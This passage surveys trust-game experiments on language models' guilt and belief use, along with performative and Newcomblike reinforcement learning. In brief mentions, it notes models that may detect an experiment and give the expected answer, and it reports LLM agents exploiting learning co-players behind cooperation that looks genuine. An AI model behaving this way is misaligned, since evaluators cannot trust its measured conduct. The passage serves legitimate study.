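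*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) used both probes and direct questions to measure the beliefs of Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B about what an opponent would do. In most tests, probes recovered hidden facts about the game more accurately than the models' answers to direct questions did. Asking a model what the truster expects may therefore reveal less than the model represents internally.

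The estimates had only a limited effect on play, though. In simple two-action games, the researchers steered models towards a different belief about the opponent's strategy. In about 70 per cent of 300 trials, this moved play closer to how the model would act against such an opponent, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. In about 95 per cent of games, the model would have earned more by playing the best reply to its decoded belief. So finding q inside a trustee with a probe does not establish that the trustee uses it.

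Guilt requires a second-order belief, which may be harder to find. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews work by Zhu and co-authors, who found that models represent another person's belief separately from the facts and that steering this representation changed the models' answers on theory-of-mind tests. It also reviews work by Bortoletto and co-authors, who found that irrelevant changes in wording shifted the representations of other people's beliefs.

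Steering can also change generosity directly. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) took a vector from a game in which one player divides money and applied it to a truster. This raised average investment from 16.4 to 43.2 per cent of the truster's money, while reversing the vector lowered it to 2.8 per cent. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), an altruism vector raised average gifts from 15 to as much as 55 dollars out of 100.

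A vector meant to raise q might accidentally make the trustee more generous. To check, the experimenter could let the trustee send an extra gift that the truster doesn't know is possible. Greater generosity should increase such gifts, but guilt should not, because the truster won't be disappointed at missing a gift she never expected.

### A test of promises and expectations

A full test can use the standard trust game, with the model as trustee. The model first exchanges messages with a truster. The experimenter then varies three things independently:

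- whether the model has promised to share or has sent a neutral message of similar length
- whether it now faces the same truster or a new one, who received the same kind of message from another agent
- whether the truster it faces expects sharing with probability 0.2 or 0.9

Before the model chooses, it sees the truster's forecast and is told that she didn't know it would be passed on. The forecasts should differ for a reason unrelated to her character, such as a random draw that determines whether she saw a record of trustees who mostly shared or one of trustees who mostly grabbed.

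The table gives the predictions for a promise cost of 6 or a guilt sensitivity of 1. "Guilt only after own promise" is the conditional guilt that Ederer and Stremitzer proposed for people, and "Reaction to the word" describes a model that shares whenever its transcript contains a promise.

| Message and partner | q | Promise cost | Simple guilt | Guilt only after own promise | Reaction to the word |
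|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise, same truster | 0.9 | shares | shares | shares | shares |
| Promise, same truster | 0.2 | shares | grabs | grabs | shares |
| Promise, new truster | 0.9 | grabs | shares | grabs | shares |
| Promise, new truster | 0.2 | grabs | grabs | grabs | shares |
| Neutral message, either truster | 0.9 | grabs | shares | grabs | grabs |
| Neutral message, either truster | 0.2 | grabs | grabs | grabs | grabs |

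Each theory has its own pattern. Without the new truster, a promise cost and a reaction to the word would look the same.

One part of this is easier with language models than with people, because the experimenter can save the transcript just after the model has written its promise, make copies, and continue each copy differently. The same agent with the same promise then faces both forecasts and both partners, and no copy contains any trace of the others. Ederer and Stremitzer's dictators had to consider both devices side by side. Even with copying, models that promise may differ from those that don't. To compare promising with not promising, the experimenter has to choose the message at random, for example by allowing the model to send only one of the two messages.

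Real models may have some promise cost and some guilt. Varying the payoff from grabbing, g, can measure both. Under the additive formula, with promise cost c and with m equal to 1 after a promise and 0 otherwise, the model is indifferent when

g = 10 + cm + 10θq

With c = 2 and θ = 0.6, a model that has made no promise switches from sharing to grabbing at 11.2 when q is 0.2 and at 14.8 when q is 0.8. A promise raises both thresholds by 2. These thresholds apply only if the model responds to payoffs. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) found that GPT-4o's cooperation hardly changed with payoffs, and c and θ would mean little for such a model.

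A model that passes this test might still be reacting to a high number next to the word "expects". The experimenter should therefore also convey q indirectly, through the record the truster saw, a remark she made or the announced chance that her partner would be switched. If the model shares at the same rate across very different texts that imply the same q, it probably estimates q from the transcript and uses that estimate to choose.

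To have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in sharing from 50 to 60 per cent, the experimenter needs about 390 independent observations in each condition. Hundreds of answers to one prompt do not meet this requirement, because they show only how the model responds to that wording. A better design would use many versions of the game and treat each version as one observation, as Vanberg treated each session.

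### Recall, wording, personas and awareness

The payoffs of the standard trust game come from a well-known experiment, and the training data of most large models probably include descriptions of it. A model might therefore share after a promise because it is reproducing the published result. New payoffs and a new story make this less likely. The experimenter can also ask the same model, in a separate conversation, to predict what human participants would do. If the model's choices closely match these predictions even in unfamiliar games, it may be imitating people in general, which is harder to rule out than reproduction of one study.

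Prompt wording can have large effects on models' choices. Cook, Modig and colleagues (2025) found that most models preferred equal splits when dividing money, but that this preference shifted when a prompt hid the social setting. Sobotka and colleagues handled this well by renaming the actions, reordering the prompt and retelling the games as realistic scenarios, and their main findings about beliefs held up.

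Assigning the model a persona may also affect its choices. *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (2025) uses a trust-game prompt that opens by calling the model a helpful, profit-maximizing or risk-seeking assistant, among other things. A trustee may then share or keep the money because that fits the description it was given. The main version of the test should therefore include no persona and no instruction to maximise. The experimenter can then add each separately to measure how much it changes the results.

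A failure to respond to q is also hard to interpret, because the model may not have understood the forecast. In *Doing Things with Words* (2025), GPT-4o-mini agents received explicit statements of other people's first- and second-order beliefs but did not use them to interpret what a speaker meant. Newer models may well do better. A few questions after the game about what the truster expected would show whether a model had understood the forecast.

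Finally, a model may recognise that it is in an experiment. A forecast in a short prompt is a strong hint about what the experimenter is studying, and the model might share because it infers that sharing is the approved answer. As a control, the experimenter can show it an equally prominent forecast by a truster in somebody else's game. A model motivated only by simple guilt would have no reason to respond to that number. The experimenter can also place the decision in a long and ordinary task, such as a workplace chat. But agents in such settings sometimes promise things they cannot do, a problem that *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines. The experimenter would have to confirm that the agent could have kept its promise before treating a broken one as a choice.

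## Learning when other agents predict the policy

In the test proposed for language models, the experimenter sets the truster's forecast. Outside an experiment, a truster usually forms her own forecast from what she knows about the trustee, so it changes when his policy does. The objective of a trustee who is still learning therefore keeps changing, because each change in his policy also changes how much guilt he would feel.

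### A fixed reward with moving probabilities

Suppose a designer stores the prediction q in the state. Sharing earns 10 and grabbing earns 14 − 10θq, so the reward is a fixed function of the state and the action. But the probability of reaching a state such as "q = 0.9" depends on the policy. If the truster predicts well, an agent that shares 90 per cent of the time is always in that state, and one that shares 20 per cent of the time never is.

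In an ordinary Markov decision process, the next state may depend only on the current state and action, so it cannot also depend on the agent's policy through other agents' predictions. When it does, the value of a policy π is still the sum of P(h | π) · R(h) over all histories, but π affects the probabilities both through the agent's actions and through what others predict. Because of the predictions, value can be nonlinear in the probability p of an action, as in the gift sender's 2p(1 − p), even though the reward is fixed.

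*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies how standard learning algorithms behave when other agents predict the policy. Its Newcomblike decision process has states, actions and a discount factor, but the rewards and transition probabilities may depend directly on the policy as well as on the state and action. The other agents need not respond rationally.

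Their first example is a self-driving car. Suppose the car chooses at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style, and other drivers don't know which. The results may favour careful driving, because the drop in accidents outweighs the longer journeys. But if a company then sells cars that are always careful, other drivers learn this and cut them off. Journeys take even longer and some of the safety benefit disappears, so the experiment overestimated the benefit of careful driving.

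Newcomb's problem, which gives the process its name, has the same structure. In Bell and colleagues' version, an open box contains 5, and a closed box contains 10 with probability p, where p is the probability that the agent takes only the closed box.

- Taking only the closed box is worth 10p.
- Taking both boxes is worth 5 + 10p.

At every p, taking both boxes gives 5 more than taking only the closed box. But the policy's average reward is 5 + 5p, so the best policy is to always take only the closed box.

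### Ratifiable policies

Bell and colleagues consider learners that estimate the total reward that will follow each action in each state, called its Q-value. The learner mostly takes the action with the highest Q-value and updates its estimates from what happens. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one, whatever the learner's current policy is. The learner therefore ends up always taking both and earns 5, while the best policy earns 10.

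A policy is strongly ratifiable if every action it takes has the highest expected reward, given that the environment responds to that policy. Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner's policy converges, the limit must be strongly ratifiable in every state that the learner visits infinitely often. The proof assumes that the learner eventually almost always takes the action with the highest Q-value, and that its Q-values become accurate once its policy settles. Under these assumptions, if another action were better, it would eventually have a higher Q-value and the learner would switch to it.

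A learner that explores too little has to satisfy only a weaker condition, that all the actions it keeps taking are equally good. Every deterministic policy meets this condition, so a learner that stopped taking both boxes early on could keep taking only the closed one.

At least one strongly ratifiable policy exists whenever rewards and transitions change continuously with the policy, but without continuity there may be none. Bob wants to propose only if Alice doesn't expect it. If she expects a proposal whenever its probability is at least 0.9, he has no ratifiable policy, for the same reason that he had no equilibrium. He also has no best policy, because proposing with probability p is worth p when p is below 0.9, but the value drops to 0.1 when p reaches 0.9.

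### Learners that never settle

A learner may never reach a ratifiable policy even when one exists. In Death in Damascus, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death goes to the city where he predicts the man will be. If the man stays with probability p and survival is worth 10, staying is worth 10(1 − p) and fleeing is worth 10p. These values are ten times the gift sender's utilities for flowers and chocolates when the recipient predicts her policy. The only ratifiable policy is to choose by tossing a fair coin.

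An ε-greedy learner takes the action with the highest Q-value, except when it occasionally experiments, which it does less often over time. It never chooses between two actions with equal probability, so it cannot converge here. As a gift sender, it would send flowers until chocolates looked better, then send chocolates until flowers looked better. Over a long period it might send each gift half the time, as in the psychological equilibrium. But a recipient who can read the current policy would almost never be surprised, so the sender would earn close to 0 instead of 1/2.

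A softmax learner does better in this kind of problem. It takes actions with higher Q-values more often, and a temperature setting controls how strongly it favours them. Bell and colleagues tested it on a version of Death in Damascus in which the man gets 5 instead of 0 if Death finds him in Aleppo. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best one, is to flee to Aleppo with probability 2/3. The learner reliably converged to this policy if the temperature fell slowly enough.

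Lowering the softmax temperature slowly does not always make a learner converge. Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy is to take each with equal probability. Near that policy, taking an action more often makes it more attractive, so small imbalances grow. They prove that a broad class of learners, including softmax learners with a falling temperature, almost surely never converges in this problem. They suspect that these learners also fail to converge in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who plays with the learner's own probabilities, when a win gives a reward of 1 and a loss gives −10. In their simulations of that game, an ε-greedy learner switched between actions in longer and longer cycles.

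Learners that assign values to whole policies avoid the mistake in Newcomb's problem because they compare 5 + 5p at different values of p. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) builds an agent for small Newcomb-like problems that evaluates plans by their lowest expected reward across the possibilities it considers. Comparing whole policies is harder when there are many states, because the number of policies grows much faster than the number of actions.

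### Ratifiability and psychological equilibrium

Checking for a psychological equilibrium also means testing each action while holding beliefs fixed. If only one player acts and the observer's belief always equals that player's policy, the strongly ratifiable policies are exactly the player's equilibrium strategies. The coin toss between flowers and chocolates satisfies both definitions, as do the disappointed bettor's two rational plans if her expectation always matches her policy.

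Ratifiability and psychological equilibrium differ when predictions are wrong. Suppose θ = 1 and a distrustful truster always predicts half the trustee's actual probability of sharing. If he always shares, q is 0.5, grabbing is worth 9, and he has no reason to change. Always sharing is therefore ratifiable, but it is not a psychological equilibrium, because she expects him to share only half the time.

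Psychological equilibrium also requires every active player to choose a best reply, while a Newcomblike process allows other agents to respond in any way. Bell and colleagues note that this difference disappears in some games. If two players in a symmetric game always follow the same policy, that policy is ratifiable exactly when it is an ordinary Nash equilibrium for both to play it.

### Three learners in the trust game

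The trust game illustrates the difference between taking a prediction as given and anticipating it. The calculation below is not a result from Bell and colleagues. Let θ be 1, let s be the trustee's probability of sharing, and suppose that the truster's predictions come to match s.

The first learner treats the current prediction, q, as fixed. It gains 10 − (14 − 10q) = 10q − 4 by sharing instead of grabbing, so it moves towards sharing when q is above 0.4 and towards grabbing when q is below 0.4. The second learner anticipates that q will follow its probability of sharing, s, and an experimenter forces the truster to trust it. Its value is 14 − 14s + 10s². The third learner also anticipates the prediction, but the truster can refuse to trust it. She refuses when s is below 1/2, and the learner then gets 5.

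| s | First learner's gain from sharing | Second learner's value | Third learner's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 14 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 1 | 6 | 10 | 10 |

With trust forced, the first learner can end up at s = 1 or s = 0, depending on whether it starts above or below 0.4. Suppose it changes s by a tenth of its gain from sharing after each round, and the truster then updates her prediction. The distance between s and 0.4 doubles each round until s reaches 0 or 1. From 0.45, s moves to 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and then 1, while from 0.35 it moves to 0.3, 0.2 and then 0. Staying at exactly 0.4 is also ratifiable, but any error moves the learner away.

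The second learner chooses s = 0 and the third chooses s = 1, as the guilty trustee did when he could commit himself. With trust forced, a designer who added guilt to make the agent considerate would therefore get an agent that feels no guilt, because everyone knows it will never share. The guilt formula is the same in both cases, but the choices differ because the truster is free to refuse in only one of them.

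These are the best policies, but a learner that improves in small steps may not reach them. The second learner's value falls as s rises to 0.7 and then increases. If it starts at s = 0.8, it moves up to s = 1 and stays there with a value of 10, although s = 0 would give it 14. The third learner's value is 5 everywhere below s = 1/2, so small changes there give it no indication of which way to move. If it starts at s = 0.6, it moves down towards 1/2.

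Refusal to trust also affects the first learner. A trustee that starts with s = 0.45 would move towards sharing if anyone trusted it, but sensible, self-interested trusters stay out, so it never reaches the state where it could learn. Ratifiability in the states it visits does not rule this out, because those states do not include the one where the trustee decides whether to share.

### Stable and optimal policies

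Research on performative reinforcement learning studies almost the same problem. *Performative Prediction* (2020) dealt with predictions that change the data they are supposed to predict. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extended the idea to agents whose policies change their own rewards and transitions. A policy is performatively stable if it is optimal in the environment it produces. It is performatively optimal if it earns the most reward after the environment has responded to it.

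When there is only one state, a performatively stable policy is the same as a strongly ratifiable one. Mandal and colleagues show with a one-state example that such a policy need not be optimal. Suppose action a gives a reward of 0.5 − 0.2x and action b gives 0.5 + 0.2x, where x is the probability of choosing a. Always choosing b is stable and has an expected reward of 0.5. Choosing a with probability 0.25 has a higher expected reward, 0.525, but it isn't stable, because b then gives a higher reward than a.

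An obvious way to look for a stable policy is to retrain repeatedly. The learner finds the best policy for the current environment, uses it until the environment has responded, and starts again. In the gift game, this process never settles on a policy. If the recipient expects flowers, the best reply is chocolates, but once he expects chocolates, the best reply is flowers again.

Mandal and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the environment changes smoothly with the policy and the objective includes a strong enough penalty for concentrating on a few actions. In the gift game, the penalty could be p² + (1 − p)². If the recipient initially expects flowers with probability 0.9, the sender now chooses p = 0.3, then 0.6, 0.45 and 0.525, approaching 1/2.

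The penalty also changes which policies are stable. In the trust game with forced trust, always sharing and always grabbing are both stable without the penalty. Adding a penalty of 10 · (s² + (1 − s)²) makes the learner choose s = 0.4 + 0.25q, so neither policy remains stable. The learner instead converges from any starting point to s = 0.53, which a guilty trustee would not choose.

More recent papers aim for the optimal policy instead. *Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) adds terms to the usual learning rule to account for how changing the policy alters the rewards and transitions. In the trust game, the usual rule gives 10s − 4, as it did for the first learner. The extra term is −10(1 − s), because a higher prediction increases the guilt the agent feels whenever it grabs. The sum, 20s − 14, is the slope of the second learner's value. At s = 0.5, the usual term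 is 1 and the extra term is −5, so the corrected learner reduces sharing where the ordinary one would increase it.

In Basu and colleagues' experiments, their method earned considerably more reward than methods that look for stable policies. Their theoretical guarantee is weaker, because it allows the result to fall short of the optimum by about 1/(1 − γ), the discounted total of a reward of 1 at every step.

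*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) estimates the slope by comparing the results of slightly different policies. With forced trust, s = 0.60 is worth 9.20 and s = 0.62 is worth 9.164, so the learner should reduce s. The method reaches a nearly optimal policy in a reasonable number of steps if a bonus for randomness outweighs the environment's response to the policy. In the trust game, the bonus must remove the false peak at s = 1. If the bonus is a multiple of the policy's entropy, a standard measure of randomness, any multiple above about 1.8 is enough. With a multiple of 2, the agent's best policy is to share about once in a thousand games.

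These methods also need time for predictions to adjust to a new policy. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) covers environments that adjust gradually and still depend on earlier policies. A learner that measured a new policy's value too soon would see the old predictions and wrongly conclude that predictions don't respond to the new policy.

### Mixtures of policies

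A mixture of policies may be stable even when no single policy is. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) considers a learner that draws a policy from a list at the start of each episode, and an environment that responds to the policy drawn. A mixture is globally stable if no single alternative policy would do better on average across the environments that the mixture produces.

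In Bob's problem, suppose he proposes with probability 0.9 in half of all episodes, when Alice expects him to propose, and with probability 0.89 in the other half, when she doesn't. He earns 0.1 in the first half and 0.89 in the second, for an average of 0.495. Against the same expectations, always proposing or always waiting would earn 0.5. The mixture is therefore almost stable, although no single policy is. If Bob can commit to a policy, the mixture is a poor choice, because proposing with probability 0.89 in every episode would earn him 0.89.

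Stability is harder to achieve with several steps. Mandal distinguishes global stability from a weaker local version, which considers only the first-order effect of a small policy change. Hedge, a simple online algorithm, reaches local stability no matter how abruptly the environment responds. It increases the probability of actions with high estimated values, weighted by how often the agent visits the state.

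A two-step version of the paper's counterexample shows the difference. At each step the agent chooses action 1 or 2. One action is safe at both steps, and the other ends the episode with no reward. The environment sets the safe action to whichever one makes the agent's policy less likely to survive. An agent that stays close to 50–50, sometimes leaning slightly toward one action and sometimes toward the other, survives about a quarter of the time. A small change at either step helps in half of the episodes and hurts by the same amount in the other half, so the mixture is locally stable. But always choosing action 1 would survive both steps in half of these episodes. Mandal proves that no mixture is globally stable in this example.

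A psychological equilibrium requires a best reply among all strategies, so it corresponds to global stability. Mandal shows that an unweighted form of Hedge comes close to global stability if the transition probabilities vary little with the policy, however much the rewards vary. This gives belief-dependent rewards an advantage. If a prediction affects only a trustee's guilt, the transitions do not vary, so a learning trustee can approach a globally stable mixture even if the truster's expectations jump. This guarantee weakens if the truster can refuse to trust, because the prediction then also affects what happens next.

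### Learning that anticipates other learners

A truster may learn from experience without reading anyone's program. In three games with such a truster, the trustee grabbed every time, because each grab lowered her expectations of him and so reduced his guilt about the next one.

The trustee was exploiting the truster's learning, but an ordinary Markov decision process can represent his problem because the state can include his record, which determines what she expects. His policy matters directly only if she responds to something besides his actions.

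Opponent shaping is the general name for methods that try to influence how other agents learn. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) traces them to work by Foerster and co-authors in 2018, which made assumptions about the other agents' learning algorithms. Lu and co-authors later treated learning itself as a larger game. A more recent method, Advantage Alignment, changes the learner's own update. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the agent's average result in that situation. With one other agent, the method replaces the learner's advantage with

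own advantage + βγ · (own past advantages, discounted) · (the other's advantage)

where β sets the strength of the effect. Suppose βγ is 0.5 and an action costs the learner 2 but helps the other agent by 3. If the learner's past advantages add up to 4, the action scores −2 + 0.5 × 4 × 3 = 4, so the learner moves towards it. If they add up to −4, the action scores −8.

This resembles the kindness formula, which also multiplies what one player has received by what she gives. The learner becomes more generous after things have gone well for it and less generous after they have gone badly. But the learner's formula includes no belief about the other agent's intentions, and its purpose is to increase the learner's own long-run reward. It also isn't a fixed reward, because an advantage depends on the agents' current policies.

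Language models can also learn to shape other agents. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), agents built on language models exploited learning co-players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and two other games. The shaper had to cooperate for longer before it could exploit co-players that initially defected, and it reduced its cooperation sooner against more cooperative ones. Someone who saw only the early rounds could easily mistake the shaper's cooperation for reciprocity or guilt.

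### Computing equilibria over several stages

Learning is unnecessary if a modeller knows the game and the players' utilities. *Expectation vs. Reality* computes equilibria for psychological concurrent stochastic games, in which players move simultaneously in a series of states and their actions affect which state comes next. A player's reward depends on the state, the actions and the player's beliefs about the actions.

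Backward induction, the usual method for games with several stages, solves the last stage first and uses the result to solve the one before. This can fail in psychological games, because a reward in the last stage may depend on what players expected in an earlier stage that the method has not solved yet. In the trust game, for example, a truster who plans to trust with probability p expects 5(1 − p) + 10pq, so the trustee's guilt depends on her earlier plan. His choice therefore depends on p, which in turn depends on what he will do, so the modeller cannot solve the last stage first.

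*Expectation vs. Reality* avoids this circularity by letting a reward depend only on beliefs about actions in the current state. The usual convention for the trust game meets this requirement, because once she has trusted him, his guilt is 10θq and q concerns only his present choice.

At each state, the algorithm tries every possible support, the set of actions each player takes with positive probability. Beliefs are correct in equilibrium, so it can replace them with the action probabilities. It then looks for probabilities that make every action in the support equally good for the player and no other action better. The trustee with θ = 1 has three supports.

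| Actions he uses | Condition | Equilibrium | Sum of both players' utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share only | 10 ≥ 14 − 10 | s = 1 | 20 |
| Grab only | 14 ≥ 10 | s = 0 | 14 |
| Both | 10 = 14 − 10s | s = 0.4 | 14 |

The algorithm keeps the equilibrium with the highest sum, s = 1, and moves back to the truster, who compares 10 with 5 and trusts. These steps take little work here, but the number of supports grows quickly, and two players with ten actions each have more than a million. The algorithm must solve a nonlinear program for each one, because expected utility is no longer linear in the action probabilities when those probabilities also represent beliefs.

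The researchers added the method to PRISM-games, a program for checking models of interacting systems, and tested it mainly on traffic examples. In one game, a car can slow down or keep its speed while a pedestrian decides whether to cross illegally. Her fear of being caught lowers her utility from crossing by μ times the probability that she crosses. With μ = 2, there is an equilibrium in which the car slows down with probability 3/4 and the pedestrian crosses with probability 1/2. With μ = 5, the pedestrian waits and the car keeps its speed in the only equilibrium.

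A longer version repeats this encounter up to ten times and counts how often the car has slowed down and the pedestrian has waited. Players notice each event with a probability called attention. As attention increased, the pedestrian crossed less often and the car slowed down less often. Computing every equilibrium was impractical, so these results are averages over only ten runs, with the equilibrium in each state chosen at random. The largest reported model had 506 states and took about a minute to solve.

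Because the method is restricted to current beliefs, it can handle only some motives. In the ultimatum game, a responder's view of a greedy offer depends on what the proposer expected when he made it. The researchers therefore had to treat the offer and the response as simultaneous, which cannot represent a responder who reconsiders the proposer's intentions after seeing the offer. In this version, they selected an equilibrium with a greedy offer that the responder accepts when neither player cared about reciprocity, and one with a fair offer when both players had a reciprocity weight of 1.
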